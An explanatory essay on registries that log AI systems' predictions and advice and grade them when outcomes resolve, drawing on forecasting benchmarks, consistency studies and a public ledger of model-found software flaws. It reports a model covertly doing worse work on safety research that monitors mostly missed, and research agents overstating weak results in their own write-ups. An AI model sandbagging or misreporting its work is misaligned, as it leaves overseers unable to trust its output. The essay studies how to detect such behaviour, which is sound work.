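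A forecasting system also includes its search tools and instructions, which can change even if the model doesn't. For *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues wanted to test a leading forecaster published earlier that year, but they couldn't reproduce it because Google had retired parts of the news service it relied on.

### Questions that resolve early

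Short-range questions resolve first, so a young record consists mostly of them. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected in early 2026 that ForecastBench's resolved questions leaned toward short-range topics with plenty of data, while longer-range questions requiring more judgment were still pending. AI systems have since overtaken the standings it quoted, but the objection is still a good one because long-range questions take just as long to resolve when models improve.

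Suppose a system is right on 90% of short-range questions and 60% of long-range ones, and a registry holds 100 of each. After a year, 95 short-range and 10 long-range entries have resolved. The system was right on about 87% of the resolved entries, but only about 62% of its pending answers are right.

Scoring the two kinds separately helps, but another bias can remain. A question about whether something will happen by a certain date can resolve "yes" at any time, but usually can't resolve "no" until the deadline. If 100 questions each ask about an event with a 30% chance of happening within ten years, and the events that happen are spread evenly over the decade, about nine questions will have resolved after three years, all of them "yes". A forecaster who said 30% every time has a Brier score of 0.49 on those nine, while one who said 90% has 0.01 (lower is better). After ten years, when all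 100 have resolved, the first forecaster scores 0.21 and the second 0.57. A registry can avoid this bias by scoring such questions only when the whole batch reaches its deadline.

AI systems can do well on one question and badly on another about the same subject. One set of unpublished laboratory experiments in *Science Prediction Universe* measured two properties of battery electrolytes, each made by dissolving the same salt in a different solvent. The AI systems had to rank the solutions by each property. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0. For electrical conductivity, all 13 systems scored between 0.89 and 0.95. For the range of voltages that the solutions could withstand, the 12 systems that received a score were between −0.55 and 0.07. A registry that had resolved only the conductivity entries would have shown excellent results for "electrolytes", and a chemist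 who therefore trusted the systems to choose a solvent by voltage range would have done no better than by guessing.

### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) shows how this can happen with human forecasters. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about threats to humanity, some as far ahead as 2100. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public.

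Developments in AI badly surprised both groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
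| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four mistakes are related, since anyone who expected slow progress would have made all of them. But they show that superforecasters' good record on other subjects did not carry over to AI. Expecting faster change everywhere would not have worked either, because both groups were too optimistic about green technology. For example, the superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the actual price was $7.50.

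The organizers had also hoped to learn whose views on long-term risk to trust. They found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The accurate forecasters disagreed about the long-term risks as much as the others did, so knowing who they are doesn't tell us which estimate to believe. Nobody can yet measure whether short-range accuracy predicts long-range accuracy. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%.

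More recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low as well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself forecast in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, and the proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November. According to Alexander, leading forecasters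 that summer had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem in 2026 at only 5%.

Todd's comparison has the early-resolution bias described above. Several of the forecasts were for the end of 2026, but Todd graded them in October. By then it was clear that some were too low, but those that looked too high could still come true. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in annualized AI revenue by the end of the year may be one of these.

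The errors look smaller when every forecast's deadline has passed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly close. The median for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. Forecasters were too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, where they predicted 62% and the result was 82%. Some forecasters have also expected too much progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, and they later revised this to about 75%.

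But the early-resolution bias can't explain a gap as large as the one between 32% and 94%, and the biggest misses in Epoch AI's list were also underestimates. Alexander reports that some experts still doubt that forecasting AI is a special problem. Even so, a registry should judge a pending forecast about AI by the forecaster's record on AI rather than on elections and sports.

### Work that nobody can check

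A track record covers only outputs that somebody eventually checked. If a system does worse work when checking is difficult, its record will overstate the quality of its pending entries, and collecting more resolved entries won't reveal the problem. OpenAI (2026) reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors mostly missed this. An earlier model had shown essentially no such gap, so its good record would have given no warning about Astra.

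That report is about reluctance to do certain work, not long-range forecasts, so it doesn't show that any model tries less hard on questions that resolve late. Still, it makes equal effort an unsafe assumption. A model can easily tell from a resolution date of 2040 that nobody will grade its answer soon.

The amount of visible work is not a reliable guide to quality either. GPT-6 Astra typically spent 4.8 times as long on each *Science Prediction Universe* task at its highest effort setting as at medium effort, but scored no higher.

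Random checks would be a better safeguard, at least for predictions that a laboratory could test now. Suppose a registry has 60 such entries pending, tests 20 chosen at random, and finds that 12 are right. It would then estimate that 60% of all 60 entries are right, give or take about 18 percentage points. Choosing at random avoids favoring easy or popular subjects, and if the system can't tell which entries the registry will test, it can't save its effort for those. This won't work for a forecast about 2040, because there is nothing to measure yet.

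### When the models agree with each other

*Science Prediction Universe* is a good test of whether to trust an answer that several models agree on before the outcome is known. It has many models' answers to the same questions, along with the measured results.

The benchmark has 116 tasks from chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine. In each, an AI agent reads the plan for a set of real experiments and predicts how they rank by result, for example ordering 13 versions of a chemical reaction by how much product each gave. The agent has eight hours, a computer with a graphics processor, and web access, but is not allowed to look up the original study. A separate program holds the measured results and grades the ranking.

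The score is Spearman's rank correlation. If *d* is the difference between an experiment's predicted and measured rank, and there are *n* experiments without ties, it equals

1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / [*n*(*n*² − 1)].

If an agent ranks four experiments correctly except for swapping the top two, the sum of *d*² is 2 and the score is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A reversed ranking scores −1.

Of the 116 tasks, 100 are public and come from 85 papers that appeared in *Nature* and related journals between January 2025 and August 2026. The agent isn't shown the answers, but they are in the published papers. In 110 of the 1,300 runs on these tasks, a search or other tool returned something that identified the source study, though those runs did not score clearly better than the rest. The other 16 tasks use unpublished experiments, so no model could have seen the results.

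Tu and colleagues tested 13 systems, counting the two effort levels of GPT-6 Astra separately. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best average on the public tasks, 0.478, but on only 44 tasks, because a safety filter made it refuse most of the biology and chemistry tasks and all of the medicine tasks. GPT-6 Astra came second, with 0.431 on all 100 tasks, and the lowest average was 0.227. A typical run put 64% of pairs of experiments in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. On the unpublished experiments, 12 of the 13 systems did significantly better than random.

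The systems have some ability to predict the results of experiments, but they are often wrong. Their exact scores depend on which tasks are in the benchmark, and its builders chose most of the public tasks partly by how difficult an early version of the test was for GPT-6 Astra.

The systems agreed with one another much more than they agreed with the laboratory results. On the same scale, the average agreement between two systems was 0.52, and their average score against those results was 0.33. Agreement was higher than accuracy on 81 of the 100 public tasks.

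By a rough calculation, two rankings that each correlate with the truth at 0.33 and have unrelated errors should correlate with each other at only about 0.33 × 0.33 = 0.11. The expected figure is somewhat higher because some tasks are easier than others, but it is still far below the observed 0.52. Most of the agreement must therefore come from something other than the measured results. Noisy measurements could in principle produce the same pattern by lowering the scores of models that had all found the true order. But to explain the whole gap, the measured orders would have to correlate with the true ones at only about 0.46, which seems unlikely because experts selected the studies and avoided comparisons between nearly equal results.

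Shared habits are a more likely explanation. When experiments differ in temperature, concentration or some other quantity, the agents tend to predict that the result rises or falls steadily with it. In such cases, a quarter of their rankings followed this pattern almost perfectly, compared with 11% of the measured rankings.

The systems tended to score better on the tasks where they agreed more, with a correlation of 0.56, and the average of their rankings scored 0.081 higher than the average submission. Averaging cancels the errors that differ between systems but keeps the ones they share. On one cancer task, 11 systems agreed at 0.90, but their average score was 0.27.

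Disagreement is more informative, because two different rankings can't both be completely right. On a task about copper-gold electrodes, seven systems gave the same order and four gave exactly the reverse. The scores of opposite rankings always add up to zero, so it was certain before the laboratory results came in that at least one group would do no better than chance. Both groups turned out to be close to chance, with the majority scoring −0.03 and the minority 0.03. Only GLM-5.3, which gave a different order, did well, scoring 0.54, and a majority vote would have discarded its answer.

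### Testing a forecaster for contradictions

Checking a single system's answers against each other has a similar limitation. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a forecaster that puts Argentina's chance of winning the World Cup at 50%. If it also puts Argentina's chance of surviving the group stage below 50%, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but we can't tell which.

Andrews and Sarkar measure the size of such contradictions by treating each probability as the price of a bet. In one of their examples, a model gave a 40% chance that a stock's return would fall in one range, 38.33% for the range next to it, and 81.67% for the two ranges combined. The first two add up to only 78.33%. Someone could bet on each range separately and against the combined range, with a third of a dollar at stake on each bet, and be sure of gaining

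(0.8167 − 0.4000 − 0.3833) / 3 ≈ $0.011.

A set of bets that wins whatever happens is called a Dutch book, and it exists only if the probabilities contradict one another. The guaranteed profit also gives a minimum for the error. In this example, at least one of the three probabilities must be off by at least 1.1 percentage points. It gives no maximum, because the first two probabilities could each be 30 points too high and the third 60 points too high, and they would still add up. Forecasts can be consistent and still far from correct, as they would be if a forecaster were certain that every stock would rise by exactly 150%.

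Consistency can't show that a forecast is true, but it might still help to identify good forecasters before any results arrive. Andrews and Sarkar ranked 15 models by consistency and by the accuracy of their next-day forecasts, and the two rankings correlated at 0.91. Part of this correlation may be an artifact, because some of the models had training data from after the forecast dates, and a model that had memorized the outcomes would be both accurate and consistent.

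Paleka and colleagues had earlier found a weaker relationship that varied a lot between checks. One of the best tested conditional forecasts, using the rule that

P(*A*) × P(*B* | *A*) = P(*A* and *B*).

Violations of this rule correlated with worse Brier scores at 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. For a simpler rule, that the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. A forecaster can also satisfy the simpler rule by answering 50% to every question.

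Consistency would probably become less informative if developers trained for it. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that answered related questions and adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. It did better on the consistency checks it had adjusted for, but not reliably on other checks or at forecasting. Training on the outcomes of real events seems to work better. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), an overview by Andrews, cites an experiment in which this training also reduced a model's contradictions, although that wasn't the goal. Consistency may therefore be mostly a by-product of knowing more about the world, but a developer can also make a model more consistent without improving its knowledge.

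Andrews and Sarkar found that contradictions in the forecasts of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from 2025, almost disappeared when they asked about all 14 related events in one prompt instead of separately. Irrelevant remarks had the opposite effect. Telling the model "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made its forecasts significantly less consistent. A registry that publishes a consistency score should therefore publish the exact prompts too.

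Simple checks may also find few problems. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested already handled basic relations correctly, such as events that can't both happen. Harder checks still find problems, including on questions that won't resolve for years. GPT-OSS-120B's guaranteed loss per dollar staked was about 0.002 on next-day returns and 0.007 to 0.008 on returns two, five and ten years ahead. The longer-range prompts were also more complicated, which could explain some of the increase.

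A model can be much better than people at a task and still give contradictory answers. The chess engine that Fluri and colleagues studied plays far above human level, but in rare cases rotating or mirroring the board changed its estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69 percentage points. A contradiction is therefore a good reason to distrust the answers involved, but not to prefer a human expert.

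Paleka and colleagues also released 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by the end of 2028. Once these questions resolve, researchers can test whether consistency in 2024 predicted accuracy on them.

### Asking the system how sure it is

The agents in *Science Prediction Universe* wrote reports on their rankings, and 63 of those reports included an estimate of the score. The median estimate was 0.61, while the median score was 0.49. A registry could correct for this overconfidence by subtracting the usual excess, but the estimates were almost unrelated to the scores, with a correlation of 0.13, so they would be little help in picking out the better rankings.

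Tu and colleagues suggest a reason. An agent would typically choose a quantity it could calculate, such as the energy of a molecule, and then test whether small changes to the calculation altered the ranking. It didn't test whether that quantity determined the experimental result. Its confidence therefore reflected how stable the calculation was. Only about one report in 18 included an estimate, so the finding may not hold for agents in general.

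A probability forecast gives an estimate of how likely an outcome is, and a calibration check can test such estimates on resolved questions. The result applies to pending questions only if they are similar to the resolved ones.

### Early signals

News often arrives before the outcome. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Milkyway, a forecaster that returns to the same unresolved question several times. It compares its new forecast and reasons with the old ones, looks for evidence it missed or accepted too readily, and writes short instructions for the next attempt. When the question resolves, it can check those instructions against the outcome. Milkyway did well on two live forecasting benchmarks, and the tests suggest that the instructions helped more than forecasting again without them. But Wei and colleagues did not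 measure how well the final check works, or whether lessons from one question help with others.

Revising a prediction seems to improve it only when there is new evidence. In *Science Prediction Universe*, agents often revised a complete ranking before submitting it, but without any feedback from the experiment. In the 317 runs where the final ranking differed from the first draft, the average change in score was 0.001.

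A registry could also learn something from the direction of the revisions. A forecaster shouldn't be able to predict which way it will change its mind, because it should already have taken that into account. Suppose Juniper thinks an interim report on the asthma drug is equally likely to be good or bad, and would forecast 85% after a good report and 45% after a bad one. Its forecast today should be

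0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 45% = 65%.

If its answer is 70%, it is contradicting itself. When many entries are pending, the people running a registry can compare actual forecasts instead of asking such hypothetical questions. If Juniper's later forecasts on 300 unrelated questions average eight points lower than its original ones, the originals were probably too high. But the later forecasts could be the wrong ones, for example if a new version is too pessimistic, so the original entries should stay pending.

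### Scoring forecasters on each other's answers

For some questions, the outcome will come too late to be useful, or never. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose paying forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this might work, even though it seems circular. If several teams can't communicate, and each expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for all of them to choose.

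Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions that did resolve. They randomly assigned some forecasters to this method and scored others on the actual outcomes with a proper scoring rule. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends the method for estimates of existential risk, where waiting for the outcome is not an option.

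The experiment is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the method works when most forecasters share a mistake. In the XPT, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. Suppose one participant had privately put the chance at 30% and knew roughly what the others thought. Scored on the outcome, 30% would have received a better Brier score (0.49) than 2.3% (0.95). Under reciprocal scoring, 2.3% would have scored best, so the participant would have done worse by honestly reporting 30%, even though it was closer to the truth.

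This problem is probably worse for AI systems. Copies of one model can predict each other's answers very well without knowing anything about the subject, and models from different companies share habits like the ones in *Science Prediction Universe*. Models trained on reciprocal scores might learn to give the most predictable answer. The method seems safer with people who have different backgrounds and can't communicate, but even then a registry should show reciprocal scores separately from scores based on outcomes.

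## Registries for overseeing frontier models

No developer appears to publish a general registry of its frontier models' predictions and advice. The closest thing in use is Anthropic's (2026) public ledger of security flaws that its Claude models have found in open-source software. Each entry claims that a particular piece of code has a flaw, which people can often check within days. Most entries are therefore pending because nobody has had time to deal with them, not because they depend on future events.

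### How the ledger of software flaws works

When a model finds a software flaw, Anthropic publishes only a hash of the report and a date until it notifies the software's maintainers, because attackers could exploit the flaw before it was fixed. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the hashed file includes the project's name, the flaw's location, a description, the steps for reproducing it, and any severity ratings available by then. After notifying the maintainers, Anthropic adds the entry's status and the severity ratings to the public listing. When the disclosure window closes, it reveals the project and the type of flaw, and readers can normally download the original file and check that it matches the hash.

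The disclosure window is currently 90 days. For reports sent on or after January 1, 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens it to 30 days for the most severe flaws and 45 days for the rest, or to the release of a patch if that comes sooner.

Anthropic promises never to remove a hash, so a withdrawn finding stays on the list with a mark beside it. It also explains changes to its totals. Three of them fell in November, mainly because many reported findings turned out to duplicate others.

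The ledger still lacks some things a registry needs. Its dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the hashes themselves, so they don't prove when a model found a flaw. The published list of hashed fields doesn't include the model or its version, so outsiders can't work out a separate track record for each model. The ledger covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. It can leave out candidates that reviewers rejected earlier, so the success rate among its entries would probably be higher than the models' real one.

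Six outside security firms do most of the reviewing. They try to reproduce each finding they receive and judge its severity. By November 2, Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate findings, of which the firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. But of the 5,087 findings that had reached maintainers, 3,225 came directly from Anthropic without that independent check.

### 217 fixed and 4,866 waiting

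VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reviews these results critically. Glasswing is the Anthropic project that uses the models to find flaws. VulnCheck counted only 217 ledger entries marked as fixed. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives the rest of the breakdown.

| Status on November 2, 2026 | Entries |
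|---|---|
| Fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate of another finding | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 7,349 |

VulnCheck also points out that Anthropic found almost 12,000 more candidates between early September and early November, while the number marked fixed rose by 15. This is a fair criticism of a project meant to make software safer, but it is much weaker evidence that the models were wrong. The 4,866 reported entries are pending, and a maintainer who hasn't fixed a flaw may just be busy.

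The number of fixes depends on what counts as one. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares VulnCheck's count with Anthropic's dashboard, which lists 629 of the reported flaws as patched by maintainers. Only 217 of those have the status "fixed" in the ledger. The share of reported flaws that have been fixed is therefore about 4% by the ledger or about 12% by the dashboard. A resolution rule should specify what counts as a fix and who updates the entry.

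Who judges the reports matters even more. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, published 34 of Anthropic's reports. By VulnCheck's count, curl rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws, and had yet to assess nine. Depending on those nine, between 18% and 44% of the reports will count as real vulnerabilities, far below 94.2%.

Both figures may be right, because the graders applied different standards. The security firms count a finding as valid if the bug is real, even if the maintainer already knew about it or doesn't plan to fix it. Curl judged whether the bug was a security problem. Curl is also only one project, and the firms' sample may not be typical either, because Anthropic prioritizes findings that look severe. But the gap suggests that a developer who reports a headline accuracy figure should say who did the grading. Cornelißen mentions another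 analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as critical or high in severity, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

VulnCheck also checks whether attackers have used the flaws. It knows of two that have been exploited among the 442 published vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. That may be true, but a serious flaw fixed before attackers learned of it would also count as unexploited. Neither company is a neutral judge, since VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, as Cornelißen notes, and Anthropic sells the models.

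The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in June that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it (Schneier 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). The hashes partly address this objection by making it hard for Anthropic to rewrite a report after sealing it, but they don't help with findings outside the ledger. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that at least 129,000 flaws have been verified across the whole project. Many of these are presumably in participating companies' private software, where outsiders can't check them.

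### What the law requires

No law appears to require developers to log a model's outputs and score them later. The EU's AI Act comes closest. It will require high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to record events automatically, and their providers to keep the logs for at least six months. Providers will also have to monitor how well these systems perform in use. That could involve comparing outputs with outcomes, but the Act doesn't require sealed entries or resolution rules. A company that deleted its logs after six months would also lose its record of a two-year forecast before the outcome was known.

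For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act requires safety evaluations and reports of serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the main state laws on frontier models, focus on published safety plans and incident reports. Regulators will learn about some failures from these incident reports, but they can't calculate a failure rate from them, just as they can't from the incident databases for drugs and medical devices.

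### Forethought's reliability tracking

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes something similar to a registry for people and organizations. The nonprofit, which studies the effects of advanced AI, describes a browser tool that would rate public figures on how reliable their past statements have been. The tool would collect a person's statements, take a sample of dated claims, and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. A language model would then check whether the factual claims agreed with primary sources, the predictions came true and the promises were kept on time. Readers could see a separate rating for each kind of claim and adjust the method.

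Forethought thinks such ratings are more or less feasible already, for between a few cents and a few hundred dollars per person. It is more worried about whether people would use and trust the ratings, and whether someone would sue. People could also game the system by saying only boring things or by deleting predictions that turned out wrong, so the tool would track who makes interesting claims and who deletes old ones.

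The proposal deals with vague claims by averaging over their plausible meanings. That may be the best anyone can do with an old speech, but it gives the grader a lot of discretion. Vague claims are easier to avoid in a registry of AI outputs, because its keepers can ask the model for a precise claim and a resolution rule before they log anything. They can also record every output at the source, whereas Forethought's tool could find only public statements.

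For AI models, Forethought instead suggests tests for qualities such as calibration, clarity and resistance to flattery. These would be useful, and quicker than waiting for outcomes, but they wouldn't show whether a particular piece of advice had been right.

### What to log

A frontier registry could start with four kinds of output.

| Output | What settles it | Adjudicator | Likely wait |
|---|---|---|---|
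| Predicted result of an experiment | The measured result, repeated if it is noisy | A program with access to hidden test data | Hours to weeks |
| Research judgment, such as which method to pursue | A trial of both options | Researchers outside the project | Days to months |
| Security finding | Reproduction of the flaw, then the maintainer's assessment | An outside firm, then the maintainer | Days to months |
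| Strategic advice | Dated predictions logged with the advice | An outside panel | Months to years |

Strategic advice is the hardest to grade. Suppose Juniper 2.1 advises its developer to move half of its computing budget to a new training method. If the company does well over the next three years, the advice may have had little to do with it. The registry should therefore collect predictions from Juniper that would be unlikely to come true if the advice were bad. For example, Juniper might predict that a small trial of the new method will match the current method's accuracy within two weeks, using 20% less computing. A failed prediction wouldn't prove the advice wrong, but it would give the company a reason to reconsider before spending most of the money.

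At the other extreme are predictions of experiment results, which can resolve quickly, and AI developers already run many experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) shows how quickly. It tests models on eight AI research problems. The model under test decides which experiments to run and what to conclude, while a second model, the same in every run, writes the code. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip, and its final score comes from test data that the model under test never sees.

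Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same limits and used the best human attempt at each problem as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, needing less than half as much computing time to reach the same score. The 95% interval, from 1.15 to 4.37, is wide because the results varied a lot from problem to problem.

Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from these runs. They divided each error by the typical change in score from one experiment to the next to make the errors comparable. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.61. The same experiment gives slightly different results each time, so even a perfect predictor would have some error. They ran 24 experiments nine times each and estimated that this error would be at least 0.21. The best models have an average error about halfway between 0.61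 and 0.21. If scores in a run usually moved by two points at a time, such a model would be off by about 0.8 points.

A developer could log predictions like these with almost no extra work, because it will run the experiments anyway. Opus 5.0 often wrote down numerical predictions when the researchers made it think for longer between experiments. Thousands of entries could resolve before the next version replaced the model, while two-year forecasts would still be pending.

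A good record on such entries wouldn't show that the model gives good research advice in general. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems that are easy to score, and they didn't test whether models can pick problems worth solving. In much of real research, nobody supplies a score. When they withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the human baseline to 0.54, although four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop.

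### Why a model shouldn't report its own verdict

Using a model's own write-up to decide what its experiment showed is a mistake if the model overstates the results, even though it is the quickest option.

Suppose Juniper 2.1 tries to invent a training method as good as one people have developed, achieves a tenth of that method's gain, and reports success. A registry that relied on Juniper's own report would also record a success.

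Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found something similar in practice. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent, with six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original papers' authors graded the agents' papers as conference submissions and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Among other faults, the agents had tested ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as real findings.

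The original authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. But the agents' AI reviewers agreed with the authors. Kirgis and colleagues had told the agents to get regular feedback from other AI tools, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and raised many of the problems that the human graders later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

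AI systems can be useful critics of AI work, and a registry could use them to decide which entries need a closer look. Using them as the final judges is riskier. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), AI reviewers judged five AI-written papers good enough, or nearly good enough, for a workshop, but nobody had checked how the reviewers' standards compared with human decisions. Before letting AI reviewers make final judgments, a registry could test them on old entries whose verdicts are already known.

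Ordinary peer review can't replace an adjudicator either. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which a leading AI conference had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer could submit 20 AI-written papers and announce only the three that were accepted. If a registry had logged all 20 before submission, readers would also know about the 17 rejections.

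Good human grading, however, takes a lot of experts' time. Each shadow evaluation, as Kirgis and colleagues call their method, takes days, so they studied only two papers.

### Sampling entries and holding the log

Text is easy to store, so a registry can log far more outputs than it can grade, and it should grade a random sample. If about 10% of a model's research judgments are wrong, a sample of 140 will usually give an estimate within five percentage points of the true error rate, whether the model made 10,000 judgments or a million. At two hours each, grading 140 judgments would take one person seven weeks. Important outputs should have a higher chance of selection, as long as the registry weights each graded output by the inverse of its chance of selection when it calculates the overall error rate.

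The developer shouldn't choose which outputs are graded, but it has to store most of them, because they contain customers' private information and its own research plans. Each day, the developer could send an outside body a hash of every covered output. The outside body would record the date, pick some of the hashes at random, and ask for the matching outputs. The developer couldn't alter those outputs without the hashes failing to match, and the model would have produced them before anyone chose which ones to grade.

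A developer could still cheat by leaving embarrassing outputs off the list. To catch this, the outside body could question the model through ordinary accounts and check that the hashes of its answers are on the list. To check outputs that only the company's staff can obtain, the outside body would need access to internal usage records.

The outside body could be a government institute, an auditing firm or a nonprofit. A government institute has the best chance of getting access to confidential work, but it could lose its funding or come under political pressure. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute already took part in Kirgis and colleagues' study. An auditing firm that depends on the developer for its fees has a reason to be lenient. Whichever body does the job should be able to publish the totals without the developer's permission.

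Confidentiality makes all of this less convincing to outsiders. Jaffe and Sherburn keep their research problems secret so that future models can't train on them, but this prevents others from repeating the test. A registry has the same problem with trade secrets and dangerous information. It could publish the number of entries, their statuses and their scores immediately, and the text after a fixed delay, as Anthropic does with software flaws. The delay might be two years for research plans. Some outputs, such as detailed predictions about dangerous pathogens, should probably never become public, and readers will have to rely on the auditors.

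### What each status permits

An entry's status is useful for oversight only if it changes what people do. While an entry is pending, staff might act on it in ways they can undo, but they shouldn't present it to customers or regulators as established. The developer also shouldn't use it as a training example of a correct answer, since that would teach the next model to repeat an unconfirmed answer.

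Once an outcome has confirmed an entry, people can rely on that finding and count it in the model's record, but they still can't assume that the model's other pending claims are right. If the outcome refutes the entry, someone needs to find the decisions that depended on it, so the log should record who acted on each entry and how. Otherwise, a company might learn in 2029 that a research judgment from 2027 was wrong and not know which of its current systems relied on it.

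The claim in a void entry remains untested. People may remember the claim and forget that nobody checked it, so anyone who still wants to rely on it should log it again with a better resolution rule.

### Three hundred entries without a failure

Registries are much better at measuring common mistakes than rare disasters. Suppose a model has 300 resolved entries and none of them was a serious failure. If the true chance of such a failure is *p* each time, and the entries are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that still gives this clean record at least a 5% chance of happening is the solution of

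(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which is *p* ≈ 0.01. So at 95% confidence, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. For a model that carries out a million tasks a year, that would mean up to 10,000 serious failures.

If a registry has *n* entries and no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 entries without a failure, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million.

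Even these figures are optimistic. If the adjudicators notice only half of all serious failures, the failure rate could be as high as 2% after 300 apparently clean entries. If the 300 entries come from 30 projects, and entries in the same project tend to succeed or fail together, they count as only about 30 independent entries, and the upper limit is nearly 10%. The calculation also assumes that future tasks will resemble past ones, but a clean record on drug-trial forecasts is almost no evidence of what the model would do with control of a company's servers.

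A registry can provide slightly more evidence about the risk of disasters by logging near misses, such as a safeguard blocking a model's attempt to get around a restriction. Near misses are presumably more common than disasters, so a few hundred entries might include some. Their absence is reassuring only if near misses usually precede disasters. For the worst failures, developers need other evidence, including tests that try to provoke them and limits on what the model is able to do.

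### Acting before the verdict

The argument for acting on pending advice is that waiting also has drawbacks. A security flaw stays open while people argue about whether it is real, and a research team that waited for a verdict on every suggestion would get very little done. Some maintainers have already decided not to wait, and Anthropic's optional *OSS Scanner* service sends their projects the model's reports without human review. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the bottleneck is the company's human capacity to validate findings.

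When a developer doesn't review a claim before sending it, the recipient has to. Curl's maintainers found six low-severity vulnerabilities, but they also had to deal with 19 reports that they judged not to be vulnerabilities. According to Cornelißen, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public issues since October 26, because of what it calls an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

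A simple calculation helps to separate the cases. Let *p* be the chance that the advice is right, *L* the loss that can't be recovered if it is wrong, and *D* the cost of waiting for the verdict. If the benefit of good advice will still be available later, acting now is better than waiting when

*D* > (1 − *p*) × *L*.

Suppose Juniper's advice has an 80% chance of being right, and waiting to find out would cost a company $30,000. If Juniper recommends a new setting for a training run, and a bad setting would waste $20,000 of computing before someone switched it back, the expected loss from trying it now is 0.2 × $20,000 = $4,000. That is less than the cost of waiting, so the company should try it. If Juniper recommends deleting old data that would cost $1 million to replace, the expected loss is $200,000, so the company should wait.

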